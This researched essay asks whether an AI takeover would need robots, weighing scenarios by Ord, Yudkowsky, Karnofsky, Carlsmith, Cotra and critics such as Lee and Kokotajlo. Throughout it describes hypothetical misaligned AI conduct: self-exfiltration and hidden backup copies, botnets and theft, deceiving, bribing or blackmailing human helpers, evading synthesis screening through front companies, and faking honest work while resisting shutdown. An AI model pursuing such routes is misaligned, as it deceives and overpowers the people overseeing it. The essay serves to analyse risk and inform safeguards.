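# Would an AI takeover need robots?

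## What the question is and why the answer matters

An AI takeover is an event or slow process in which AI systems gain irreversible control over humanity's future. It need not involve killing anyone. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry in some form early in the history of computing. Policymakers now mostly call it "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, uses that phrase for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, with some finding it implausible and others taking human extinction seriously as an outcome.

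Much of that disagreement is about how capable AI systems will become and what they will aim at. A smaller part is about how they could act in the physical world. Software can do this only through a person or an actuator, meaning anything that turns a signal into physical action, such as a motor, a valve or a robot arm. Some writers conclude that an AI could not safely turn against people until robots can do people's work. Others reply that software can get people to do physical work by asking, paying or tricking them or, once it holds enough power, by commanding them.

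### Why an AI might seek control

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Developers can create one by accident, because they train AI systems by rewarding behaviour, and a system can learn a goal that merely resembles the intended one. In an experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This kind of error is harmless in a game but might not be in a far more capable system, because control helps with nearly any goal. A system can't pursue its goal if people switch it off, and money, computers and influence are useful for most goals. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls these instrumental incentives, and they don't depend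 on hatred of humans. He put the chance that they lead to an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. His later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, discusses the limits of these incentives. For example, an AI whose only goal is to fetch a coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes longer.

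### Seizing control, keeping it, and outliving people

Whether an AI would need robots depends on what it would use them for. People debating this often conflate three goals: seizing control, keeping control while people still maintain the machines, and surviving after people are gone.

Suppose an AI system advises the head of a government, drafts the decrees, and comes to decide in practice what the ministries, the police and the army do. A forum post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, describes such takeovers, in which the AI rules through a human puppet who won an election or took power in a staged coup. The AI can get that far without robots because human officials and soldiers do the work, as they would under any other government.

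Once in power, the AI needs a steady supply of electricity to stay there. Storms bring down lines and transformers fail, and power engineers fix them. The AI can still do without robots as long as the engineers keep working, whether for good pay, out of fear of the police, or because they don't know who is really in charge. But engineers can strike, and a few who learn the truth can open a breaker. A power strike is more dangerous to the AI than to a human ruler because the AI can't think without electricity.

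If the engineers died along with everyone else, nobody would repair the next fault. The AI would stop when the grid failed, unless machines could do all the engineers' work and supply everything needed to keep themselves running. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, wrote in a January 2026 post that AI systems could plausibly take over and keep robust control while still relying on people for key physical tasks. But before they killed the last person, they would have to be self-sufficient, meaning able to keep running and multiplying if every human died.

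*AI-kills-everyone scenarios* notes that an AI without robots could kill everyone and itself. A system that plans ahead and must keep running to reach its goal has reason to avoid this, but it might misjudge how much it depends on people. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* that malfunctions could also cause a loss of control, without any plan or misaligned goal. The AI's need for engineers therefore protects them only if its plans take that need into account.

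People can also depend on the AI, which makes the power engineers' position weaker than it looks. They can cut the electricity, but if hospitals, banks and freight all run through the AI, they cut those off as well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organisations that keep legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, but still find it hard to intervene because they have no workable alternative. Independent fallback systems and retained human expertise would make an interruption less harmful. Without them, people may go years without daring to shut the AI off, even though they could.

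### Who or what would do the work

The literature offers six main ways for an AI to get physical work done.

| Means | What the AI would do | What must already exist |
|---|---|---|
| Paid people | Hire workers, openly or through a front company | Money, and people who will take the job |
| Persuaded or deceived people | Win them to a cause, or give a false account of what the task is for | A channel for reaching them, and some trust |
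| Coerced people | Blackmail or threaten them, or give orders through a state it controls | Something to back the threat, such as a secret or a police force |
| Hijacked machines | Take over cyber-physical systems, meaning machinery that software controls, such as power grids, tractors and cars | Connected machines with weak security, or permissions that people have already granted |
| Purpose-built robots | Direct robots made for manual work | Factories, parts and a large number of robots |
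| Nanotechnology | Design microscopic machines that build things, including copies of themselves | Knowledge that nobody has yet, and a laboratory to make the first ones |

Most of these appear in Carlsmith's list of ways an AI might gain power. His examples of how it might obtain human labour include payment, even to people willing to break the law, promises of wealth or health, moral and ideological appeals, threats and blackmail. He also expects that, other things equal, an AI would find automated infrastructure much easier to control than infrastructure that runs on human work. This is a point in favour of the view that robots matter, since human workers, unlike machines, may question what they are asked to do.

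An AI could also use one means to get another. It could use stolen money to hire people, have them build factories, and use the factories to make robots. Cotra allows for a sequence like this when she writes that AI systems might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into providing the infrastructure. So someone who thinks an AI would eventually need robots may not disagree with someone who thinks it could begin without them.

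### Ord's remark, and the intuition against it

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk excerpted in Nautilus as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls it "a major misconception" that an AI would need robots to seize control, and blames Hollywood and the media for it. Without robots, a system can produce only words, pictures and sounds, but Ord thinks those are exactly what it needs to take control. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan were not the strongest men of their day, and they used words to get millions of others to win physical fights for them.

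Ord then sets out a pathway, meant as a lower bound on what is possible. The AI hides thousands of backup copies on insecure computers around the world. It hijacks millions more computers to form a network, called a botnet, and steals from bank accounts it can access through them. It recruits human helpers with the money, or with blackmail and propaganda. By then it is about as powerful as a well-resourced criminal underworld and much harder to get rid of. Human criminals have already taken each of these steps using only the Internet.

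The argument is strong up to that point, but the next step, from underworld to world power, is weaker. Ord suggests several ways an AI might take it, including new weapons technologies, manipulated heads of state, and human helpers who use weapons of mass destruction, but several of these need laboratories, factories or soldiers. His dictators show that words can win control and keep it for as long as followers obey. They don't show whether an AI could do without followers, since none of them tried to rule without subjects. The same is true of Holden Karnofsky's comparison in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, which likens AIs without bodies to a huge, skilled population on another planet attacking civilisation over the Internet.

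Many people's first thought is that humans could shut down an AI that had no robots, and this is a reasonable intuition. Computers sit in buildings with known addresses and, unlike people, need uninterrupted electricity. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios* argues that an AI that has not yet replaced its human workers depends on a few data centres, which could be stopped by airstrikes, sabotage, kill switches or power cuts. Ord's scattered backups only partly solve this problem, because a copy on a stolen hard drive is difficult to erase but does nothing until it runs on suitable hardware. An AI that works through people must also keep many of them obedient or unaware of its plans, possibly for years, and any of them may tell others.

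Physical work is also slow. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has reported on delivery robots and self-driving cars, says such machines always take longer to spread than people expect. But in a debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), he grants that an AI could in theory run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces. The slow spread of robots is a serious problem for any plan that needs chips, fuel and repairs for decades with nobody around, but much less of a problem for one that needs a few thousand people to follow orders for a month.

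### The takeover threshold

The takeover threshold is the least capability with which an AI could take over, given how the world is equipped and defended at the time. The idea follows from Carlsmith's remark that the success of a bid for power depends on both the system's absolute capability and the strength of the constraints and opposition it meets.

To take over a country where people drive the trucks, run the substations and carry the parcels, an AI model would have to win over or fool many of them. The same model might need only skill at breaking into computers if software drove the trucks, opened the breakers and directed several million general-purpose robots. A long series of ordinary purchases could therefore make a takeover possible for a model that hasn't improved.

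Cotra makes a related point about self-sufficiency. Companies might own an AI that could run the entire AI supply chain (the mines, chip factories, power plants and data centres that make AI and keep it going) but still have people build and maintain the power plants. If those people died, the AI might struggle to produce the robots it needed in time. Robot bodies might be all it lacked. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, another forum post, argues that an AI able to do remote work could probably also operate robots once someone had built the actuators.

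Robots are only part of the equipment that matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* highlights the systems an AI works with, such as energy grids or financial systems; the channels through which it can affect the world; and the actions it is authorised to take, such as running code or moving money. Stix and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect economic and strategic pressure to expand all three. Unless someone manages that pressure, they think society will probably reach what they call a state of vulnerability, in which advanced AI systems have, or could get, everything they need to cause a loss of control once something triggers them. Carlsmith, however, expects the world that faces such systems to be much better than the world of 2021 at detecting and containing bad AI behaviour, partly because it will have other AI systems to help.

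The threshold also affects whether an AI would try. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith argues that an AI with a doubtful chance of success has to weigh how bad a failed attempt would be and what it could gain by behaving well instead. The number of routes to takeover matters too. If every route requires hacking data centres or lying to people, then even fairly crude training might block them all, provided it gives the AI a strong enough aversion to both. Each new kind of software-controlled machine may add a route that the training did not cover.

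### How much warning people would get

If an AI takeover has to wait for robots, people will at least see them, because factories are large and walking machines are easy to notice. Governments could count the robots or restrict who controls them. A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, proposed that repair robots should obey only an on-site operator, who might run up to ten at once. RAND, an American research organisation, already treats the convergence of robotics and advanced AI as a national security risk.

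Even if robots make the danger visible, people may not act on it. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions were still an unsolved problem when he wrote in 2021. Robots would also work less well as a warning because people will be pleased to have them.

If a takeover can start without robots, the danger may arrive as soon as a capable enough model does, with no visible physical sign. Warning would then have to come from the behaviour of AI systems. Carlsmith uses "warning shots" for cases in which weaker systems are caught lying, breaking out of test environments or taking resources without permission. He expects fewer of them as systems grow more capable, whether or not their goals have improved, because a more capable system can better predict what people will detect. *The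 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from August 2026, cites work on autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown as evidence about component capabilities, but not as proof that present systems could cause a full loss of control. If a takeover doesn't need robots to begin, safeguards belong around the model, including controls on the accounts it can open and the money it can spend unsupervised, and they must be in place before robot factories exist. Cotra agrees about the timing, although the milestone she watches is self-sufficiency.

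The idea that an AI would need robots first is much less reassuring if it could use nanotechnology instead. According to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios*, an AI that built ordinary robots in bulk would be attacked before it had finished. Microscopic machines that copy themselves would need no visible build-up. The post's guess is that synthesising the necessary DNA would take a few weeks and the first round of copying a few days. Nobody has made such machines, and many people doubt that anyone could.

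## Yudkowsky's case: one deceived helper and a mail-order laboratory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that an AI without robots could get from the Internet into the physical world within days. It would design molecules, order them from commercial laboratories and get somebody to mix what arrived in the post, so it would need very little help from people. The mixture would assemble itself into a crude microscopic factory, which would build better ones. If this worked, the AI would seize control, keep it and stop needing people almost in a single step, because the machines that defeated humanity could also do the work people had done.

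### How the scenario changed

Yudkowsky (2008) set out the scenario in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The AI first solves the protein folding problem, so it can predict the shape that a chain of amino acids will fold into, which largely determines what the protein does. It then emails sequences to firms that make DNA and proteins to order, some of which advertised a 72-hour turnaround. It also finds one person it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the products. The combined products form a primitive system that takes instructions from outside, perhaps as sound from a loudspeaker, and builds more advanced systems.

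Yudkowsky guessed that all this might take about a week. For an AI thinking a million times faster than a person, a week would amount to about 19,500 years of thought, and he conceded that with that long to think, he might find a better way himself. The AI's aim at this stage is what he called "rapid infrastructure", a way of acting on the world at its own speed. With that, it wouldn't need "marching robot armies" or blackmail.

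Yudkowsky's 2022 MIRI essay, *AGI Ruin*, cuts the story to a few lines and adds an ending. In this version, the AI bribes or persuades a helper who doesn't know an AI is involved. The resulting machines copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world, and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could do. His broader claim is that a powerful enough mind with a reasonable channel to the outside world would not find it hard to become independent of human infrastructure.

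The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, tells a much slower story about a fictional AI called Sable. SuperSummary's study guide to the book gives the plot. Sable steals a copy of itself from the company that trained it and runs it on 2,000 chips. It works as a remote freelancer, using generated video to get through job interviews. It befriends lonely people, bribes researchers and promotes automation in laboratories, and a human intermediary sets up advanced robots for it in a remote barn. Later it designs a virus. A researcher makes the virus on his AI's advice, thinking it is something beneficial, and it escapes from his institute. Six months later a tenth of humanity is dead. The shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation, and factories start making humanoid robots to fill the empty jobs. Sable becomes a superintelligence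 three years after leaving the company's laboratory, and only then develops nanotechnology, which takes it about a week.

The deceived helper is still there, but nanotechnology has moved from the start of the story to the end, and paid workers and robots do the work until then. Sable therefore depends on human technicians for years, which the AI in the 2008 story never did, so it wants a virus that lets it choose whom to save. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, in the book's online supplement, explains that the authors wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. They think Sable could just as plausibly have gone straight from its first test run to superintelligence.

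A slower plan gives people more chances to stop it. Reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus (2025) points out that tighter security at the AI company might have kept Sable from stealing itself, and that tighter security at biological laboratories might have prevented the pandemic. He also finds it implausible that a plague could last for years without anyone suspecting an AI.

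### Why this route looked necessary

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin gives five reasons why nanotechnology seemed to be the only way for an AI to kill everyone and carry on:

- **Concealment.** Nobody would see the preparations, as they would with ordinary robots.
- **Speed of killing.** If everyone died at once, nobody would have time to retaliate.
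- **Independence from people.** The AI could generate its own power and would no longer need a grid that people run.
- **Speed of construction.** The first AI to try it could finish within weeks, before any rival caught up.
- **Better computing.** Microscopic machines might compute far better than chips, which would free the AI from its data centres and make it much more intelligent.

Turchin also treats these as weak points that defenders could attack, for instance by shutting down DNA synthesis laboratories or developing ways to detect nanotechnology. He found few alternatives with all five advantages, one of which was a takeover in a world where every household already owns a robot. Many people think superintelligence and nanotechnology are each unlikely, and the combination even less likely, which Turchin thinks explains much of the scepticism about AI risk. His own three-step scenario,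 in which an AI takes over one country and builds robots there, requires neither superintelligence nor nanotechnology.

These reasons explain why an AI would want nanotechnology, but they don't show that the AI could build it. The mail-order scenario works only if the machines are physically possible, the AI can design them with few or no experiments, the suppliers don't notice, and one helper is enough.

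### Whether such machines are possible

The best evidence that they are comes from living things. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes algae as solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double their numbers in less than a day. Their ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, can follow instructions for an enormous variety of products.

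The supplement also argues that engineers could do much better than evolution, which can't plan ahead and mostly keeps changes that help at every step. Evolution also builds largely with proteins, and the forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) explored what machines could do if they put atoms directly in place. One of his designs is a gear of about 3,500 atoms, and he calculated that tiny factories that place atoms this way could double in number every hour.

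Algae show that small machines can copy themselves, but computers don't control algae. A forum post, *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*, notes that an AI using ordinary biology would still have to get cells to communicate, run software together and connect to the Internet. Drexler's factories would avoid some of the limits of living cells, but nobody has built one. The book's supplement grants that early smarter-than-human AIs might not be able to build one either, but its best guess is that a superintelligence could.

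*Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), a review by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, found that the subject received little explicit attention in academia, though related fields such as DNA nanotechnology were active. This neglect makes it hard to tell whether the technology is difficult to build or nobody has seriously tried.

Yudkowsky has also misjudged the timing before. According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he forecast in 1999 that a nanotechnology catastrophe would occur between 2003 and 2015. That error is a reason to distrust confident dates, but it is weak evidence about whether the machines are possible.

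### Whether thought can replace experiment

If each delivery takes 72 hours, only two fit in a week. The AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario would therefore need a design that worked on the first or second attempt, which is the part critics attack most.

*Making Nanobots* argues that nobody, however intelligent, could do this with what people now know. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time only because other people have tested every component on it, and nanomachines have no such components. The AI could not rely on simulation instead, because large systems are in practice too complex to calculate from the laws of physics, even though physicists know the relevant laws very well. Engineers use approximate models that they have checked against experiments. The post concludes that an AI would need first-rate laboratories to build prototypes and report in detail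 how each one failed.

Sarah Constantin takes a similar view in *Rethinking AI*. In 2023 she dismissed fears of AI catastrophe, mainly because she doubted that current methods would lead to real minds. She has since dropped that doubt, but she still believes that "mastery of the physical world must flow through interaction with the physical world". She thinks papers, manuals and diagrams don't contain enough information for an AI to invent things that work on the first try. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram says much the same of biology in *Future of Science Technology QA July 18 2025 Transcript* (2025). He thinks researchers often have to run a biological process to find out what it will do.

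Yudkowsky replied to *Making Nanobots* that people told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence couldn't solve protein folding, which he considered the hardest step in his scenario. He had claimed only that a superintelligence could solve special cases, using proteins chosen because they fold predictably. Then AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that is nowhere near superintelligent, learned to predict the shapes of natural proteins in general. He thinks the post's style of argument would have ruled that out too.

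This is a good reason to be wary of claims about what an AI could never work out. But AlphaFold learned from a large database of proteins whose shapes scientists had already measured, and no such database exists for machines that nobody has made. Another commenter noted that AlphaFold still makes errors, which would accumulate in a design that has to work first time. If a machine had 100 essential parts and the AI had an independent 99 per cent chance of getting each one right, the machine would have only about a 37 per cent chance of working. A defender of Yudkowsky's view answered that a clever designer would include backups and safety margins, as bridge builders did long before anyone could calculate stresses. These help with uncertainties the designer can anticipate, but less with effects that nobody has yet observed.

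The book's supplement gives a fuller answer in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, which first concedes that an AI that thinks thousands of times faster than people would still have to wait for some test results. Similarly, if a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback, a car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour.

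According to the supplement, the AI could shorten the wait by finding the answer in old data, devising a quicker test, running many rough tests at once, or building equipment that makes later tests faster. The supplement cites the Human Genome Project, which researchers expected to take fifteen years. They finished two years early, after using better methods to map most of the genome in the final two years. This shows that people can speed up research as they go, but the project still took thirteen years and many laboratories.

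Kraus accepts that such techniques could bring very large gains but doubts that they would make self-copying factories easy to invent, especially for an AI that was only moderately superhuman. The two sides therefore disagree about how many rounds of experiments the AI would need. A hundred rounds at three days each would take about ten months if each round depended on the one before. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* notes that almost nobody is trying to estimate how long AIs with particular abilities and physical tools would take to develop technologies of this kind.

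The number of rounds also affects whether the AI needs robots. An AI that needs only two deliveries can rely on a stranger working at a kitchen table, but one that needs a thousand careful experiments needs a laboratory and people or robots to work in it. *Making Nanobots* suggests that people could delay nanotechnology for years if they wanted to, but says its argument would weaken if humanoid robots could staff a laboratory or if factories could make new machines without major refitting.

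### Whether the suppliers would notice

Firms that screen synthesis orders compare them with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Comparing sequences would do little against a nanofactory, because nobody has built one and nobody knows which sequences to look for. Questions about the customer and the purpose of the order would matter more, but an AI using a convincing front company might have good answers. It would have more trouble if it had to keep ordering, because a long series of strange requests is harder to explain than a single one.

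Governments have moved slowly to make screening universal. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework told federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen orders. The framework grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI, and its drafters considered AI mainly as a tool for human attackers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. Rules tied to research grants don't cover purchases made with private money, which an AI in Yudkowsky's scenario would use.

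AI is also changing what ordinary customers order. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the British research organisation GovAI, reports that AI agents can now do some biological design work by themselves, and that experts can use them to test far more designs than before. Most of this work is legitimate, but as unusual designs become common, suppliers will find it harder to treat an unusual order as a warning sign.

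### Whether one helper is enough

The helper in Yudkowsky's scenario doesn't have to believe in a cause, agree to hurt anyone or keep a secret, because he doesn't know what his work is for. The AI may also have little trouble raising the money to pay him. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) mentions a language model with an account on X that asked for funds to rent a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency donated by its audience.

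One untrained person could do the work only if the design needed almost no testing. Otherwise the AI would need skilled staff for longer, and they would be more likely to ask what an experiment is for. If each of 100 helpers had an independent 1 per cent chance of raising the alarm, the chance that at least one would do so is 63 per cent. Sable's network of freelancers, friends and bribed researchers is more realistic than a single stranger but much harder to keep quiet.

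Remotely run laboratories could reduce the need for helpers. Wolfram says that customers of one such company, Emerald Cloud Lab, write a script and press go, and then robots and some humans carry out the experiment. GovAI cites a 2026 example in which an AI led the design of experiments and people did the physical work. An AI could therefore already replace Yudkowsky's helper with a laboratory's staff, whose job is to do what customers ask.

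These laboratories also make the AI easier to catch. The operator has a record of every script, knows which account paid for it, and can refuse the next one. At present, some of the people who handle the samples could also notice something wrong. The economics writer Noah Smith fears what might happen once laboratories are fully automated.

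## Karnofsky's case: a population of AIs that recruits human allies

Yudkowsky's scenario needs an AI that can design things no human could. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, argued in a 2022 essay on Cold Takes that AIs no cleverer than skilled people could defeat humanity if there were enough of these AIs. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets aside why they might want to, and assumes that they would work together. In his scenario, human allies do the physical work at first and help to set up factories, which later supply robots and weapons.

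### The arithmetic

Developing an AI system takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. Karnofsky compares this with Windows, which cost Microsoft a great deal to develop but costs very little to run on one computer. The computers used to train an AI system can therefore run a huge number of copies once training ends.

His numbers come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI might need. He imagines a system, developed around 2036, that can do anything a person can do when working remotely. Training it takes 10^30 operations (single steps of arithmetic), and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The rest is division:

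- 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time for a single copy.
- A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years for one copy, or one year for 300 million copies.
- About 65 per cent of the world's 7.9 billion people were of working age, which is about 5 billion. The copies would equal about 6 per cent of them.

Karnofsky's result is several hundred million copies, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the working-age population. That is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. Copies also don't sleep, so 300 million of them running around the clock at a person's speed would work as many hours as 1.3 billion people working 2,000 hours a year. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each one.

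A reader asked how a developer that had spent its whole budget on training could afford to run anything. Karnofsky replied that investors who had funded a speculative project would probably put in as much again once it worked. Even if they didn't, computing would keep getting cheaper, and someone would soon have twice the resources training required.

### How the estimate looks now

Karnofsky's result depends on the ratio between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, a forum post, explains why increases in training compute have tended to allow more copies. Developers have increased training compute by adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and training data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of data,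 and running the model takes about two per parameter for each token it produces. The compute used for training could therefore produce about three times as many tokens as the training data contained, however large the model is, so training on more data allows more copies.

Developers have since found that they can also improve results by letting a model think for longer about each question, which makes every copy more expensive to run. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites a 2024 estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a model could run "millions" of copies of it, and argues that longer thinking would reduce the number. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* adds that longer thinking could make the first human-level AI more expensive. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power as Karnofsky assumed, his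 300 million copies would shrink to 3 million, still somewhat more than the number of people in the US armed forces.

Falling prices push the number back up. In *The plunging price of thought* (September 2026), Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, falling prices would offset a hundredfold increase in running costs in under two years. Companies are also buying much more computing power. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on it was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

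Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, speculatively estimated that OpenAI already had the hardware to run tens of millions of "digital workers", though only on the narrow set of tasks AI could then do. This put one company within about a factor of ten of Karnofsky's population eleven years before his date, but these workers could not do most people's whole jobs.

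These figures measure what the hardware could run, but companies buy hardware to serve customers. A copy writing software for a bank can't also trade shares to fund a rebellion. A misaligned AI would have to take control of the computers, or hide what it was using them for, before it had close to 300 million workers of its own.

### From copies to force

Karnofsky's plan begins from the AIs' main weakness, which is that people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The AIs therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they can safely run servers, do research and build equipment. He describes several ways to get one, most of which go roughly like this:

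1. The AIs earn money by trading on financial markets or developing valuable inventions. They can rent servers without appearing in person and sign contracts electronically.
2. They recruit people. They deceive some and threaten others. They may also make sincere promises, telling people that AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better.
3. They give these allies inventions and instructions for making money, and ask them to rent servers and buy property. Since everything officially belongs to people, the authorities may find the danger hard to detect.
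4. They use the property to build factories, drones and robots, to develop biological weapons, or to break into other people's computers and equipment. They may also get unsuspecting manufacturers to make robots with hidden back doors.
5. They acquire enough weapons and allies that governments hesitate to attack them, as governments hesitate to attack many small countries. When they are strong enough to go on the offensive, AIs elsewhere join in.

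The AIs could also stay on a company's own servers and fake the signs of honest work. Karnofsky expects people to make much of this easier by spreading AI through the economy for profit, perhaps letting it operate cars, robots and military drones. The AIs would mostly behave well while their numbers grew, like a population that puts off an uprising until it sees a real chance of success.

Keeping human-level AI rare might not help. Karnofsky describes a world with plenty of computers and few AIs as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he borrows from the researcher Carl Shulman. A single AI that escaped in such a world could copy itself with little competition for server space.

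The first three steps need very little physical work, and most of it is ordinary, such as installing servers and collecting keys. The fourth step needs builders, electricians, machinists, and a steady supply of metal and chips. People have to do all of this work until the factories have made enough robots.

### Skilled people on another planet

Karnofsky answers readers who can't see how software without a body could be dangerous by comparing AIs to skilled people on another planet. If such a population were growing fast and rivalled ours in number, he thinks it should worry us even if it had only the Internet, and a large population of AIs should worry us for the same reason. The comparison doesn't depend on superintelligence, because people already run companies, find security holes and hire staff in places they have never visited.

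But people on another planet would have their own farms and power stations, and nobody on Earth could reach them, so they could fail many times and try again. AIs would run in buildings that people own, on electricity that people supply, and a failed attempt might be their last. Karnofsky accepts that the threat of being unplugged would make things harder for them, which is why the AIs in his scenario need a headquarters.

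AIs would also have an advantage over the people on the other planet because companies would already have given them work, passwords and perhaps machines. The comparison is a good guide to how AIs could gain money and influence, but a poor guide to whether they could keep themselves running.

### Lee's objection

Timothy B. Lee argued in a 2023 essay for Understanding AI that he did not fear a takeover because nobody can control the world without workers, infrastructure and natural resources, and a rogue AI would start with none of them. Few if any robots could repair overhead power lines or underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. Lee was arguing against the idea of a sudden takeover, and he agreed with a reader that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposed preventing AI from controlling weapons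 and key infrastructure, rather than trying to stop anyone from creating a hostile AI.

Lee left Karnofsky out of the essay to save space but answered him in the comments. He imagined an AI that had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and wanted to build an army. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and know what the factory was for. The workers would realise that they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. A factory on a deserted Pacific island would first need a port and an airport, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could produce many light weapons but not the heavy equipment needed to win a global war.

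Having more copies would not solve these problems, since even 300 million AIs could not make a permit arrive sooner, but a better disguise might. Karnofsky's allies could own an ordinary drone company, with a human chief executive to meet officials. Its workers would have no reason to be suspicious. The company would sell its drones to real customers, with a back door in the software. But it could make millions of machines this way only if people wanted to buy that many, so the AI might have to wait until robots and drones were common anyway.

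Some of Lee's readers replied that an AI could use people without winning them over. One pointed out that he could earn money from a remote job and use it to hire people in cities he would never visit. AI agents now pay people to run errands. Another reader described an Amazon warehouse where the workers pack whatever the software tells them to, so they wouldn't know if a rogue AI had taken over. Lee thought this was a good example but couldn't see how it would lead to taking over the world. Strangers will do paid work that looks normal, but much of the work needed to win a war would not look normal to them.

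In *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (2024), Lee challenged the assumption that AIs would act together. Each customer of an AI company gets a separate copy, so a person threatened by one AI could ask another for help. A human chess player loses to the best chess software, but the match is much fairer if she has software of her own. Lee also thought that Karnofsky and others imagined AIs as too much like people, with ambitions of their own. He noted that ChatGPT started afresh with every conversation. Chatbots have since gained memories that last between conversations, which weakens that example, but the point about separate copies still matters.

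Karnofsky argues that having many AIs doesn't protect people if the AIs side with each other against them. A reader asked why they would, since even a small difference in goals might put two powerful AIs in conflict. Karnofsky replied that there was no clear answer, but he thought it reasonably likely that AIs developed by very similar methods would share many goals, or would find it easier to work with each other than with humans.

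### Conquerors who relied on local allies

Human rulers have always depended on other people's labour, as an AI without robots would, and few of them lost power because of it. In a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo described three conquests in which a small group of outsiders got much of its strength from local people. He warned that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

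Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. He found allies who resented Aztec rule, took the emperor hostage and governed the capital through him. When the city rebelled, Cortés escaped with heavy losses to Tlaxcala, whose people were already considering a revolt. He began his final assault in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of them too.

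Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. He seized the emperor and gave orders through him, and later ruled through a puppet, Manco Inca. Manco escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the capital and gave up as his followers grew discouraged. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about 1,000 European soldiers. With help from local allies, he had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, sometimes from enemies with more cannons than he had.

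Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors had somewhat better technology and considerably more experience of this kind of diplomacy. An AI might therefore need only a modest advantage. He imagines a war between ordinary people and people with AI advisers. The advised side wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers, using the people who obey them to suppress those who don't. A reader of Lee's 2024 essay suggested that leaders might go along with this because those who ignored an AI's better advice would lose to rivals who followed it.

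Critics of the parallel often object that smallpox devastated the Aztecs. Kokotajlo replies that the disease arrived after Cortés had fled the capital, that it also killed his allies, and that Afonso succeeded without any plague. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading some history books since writing the essay hadn't changed his overall opinion.

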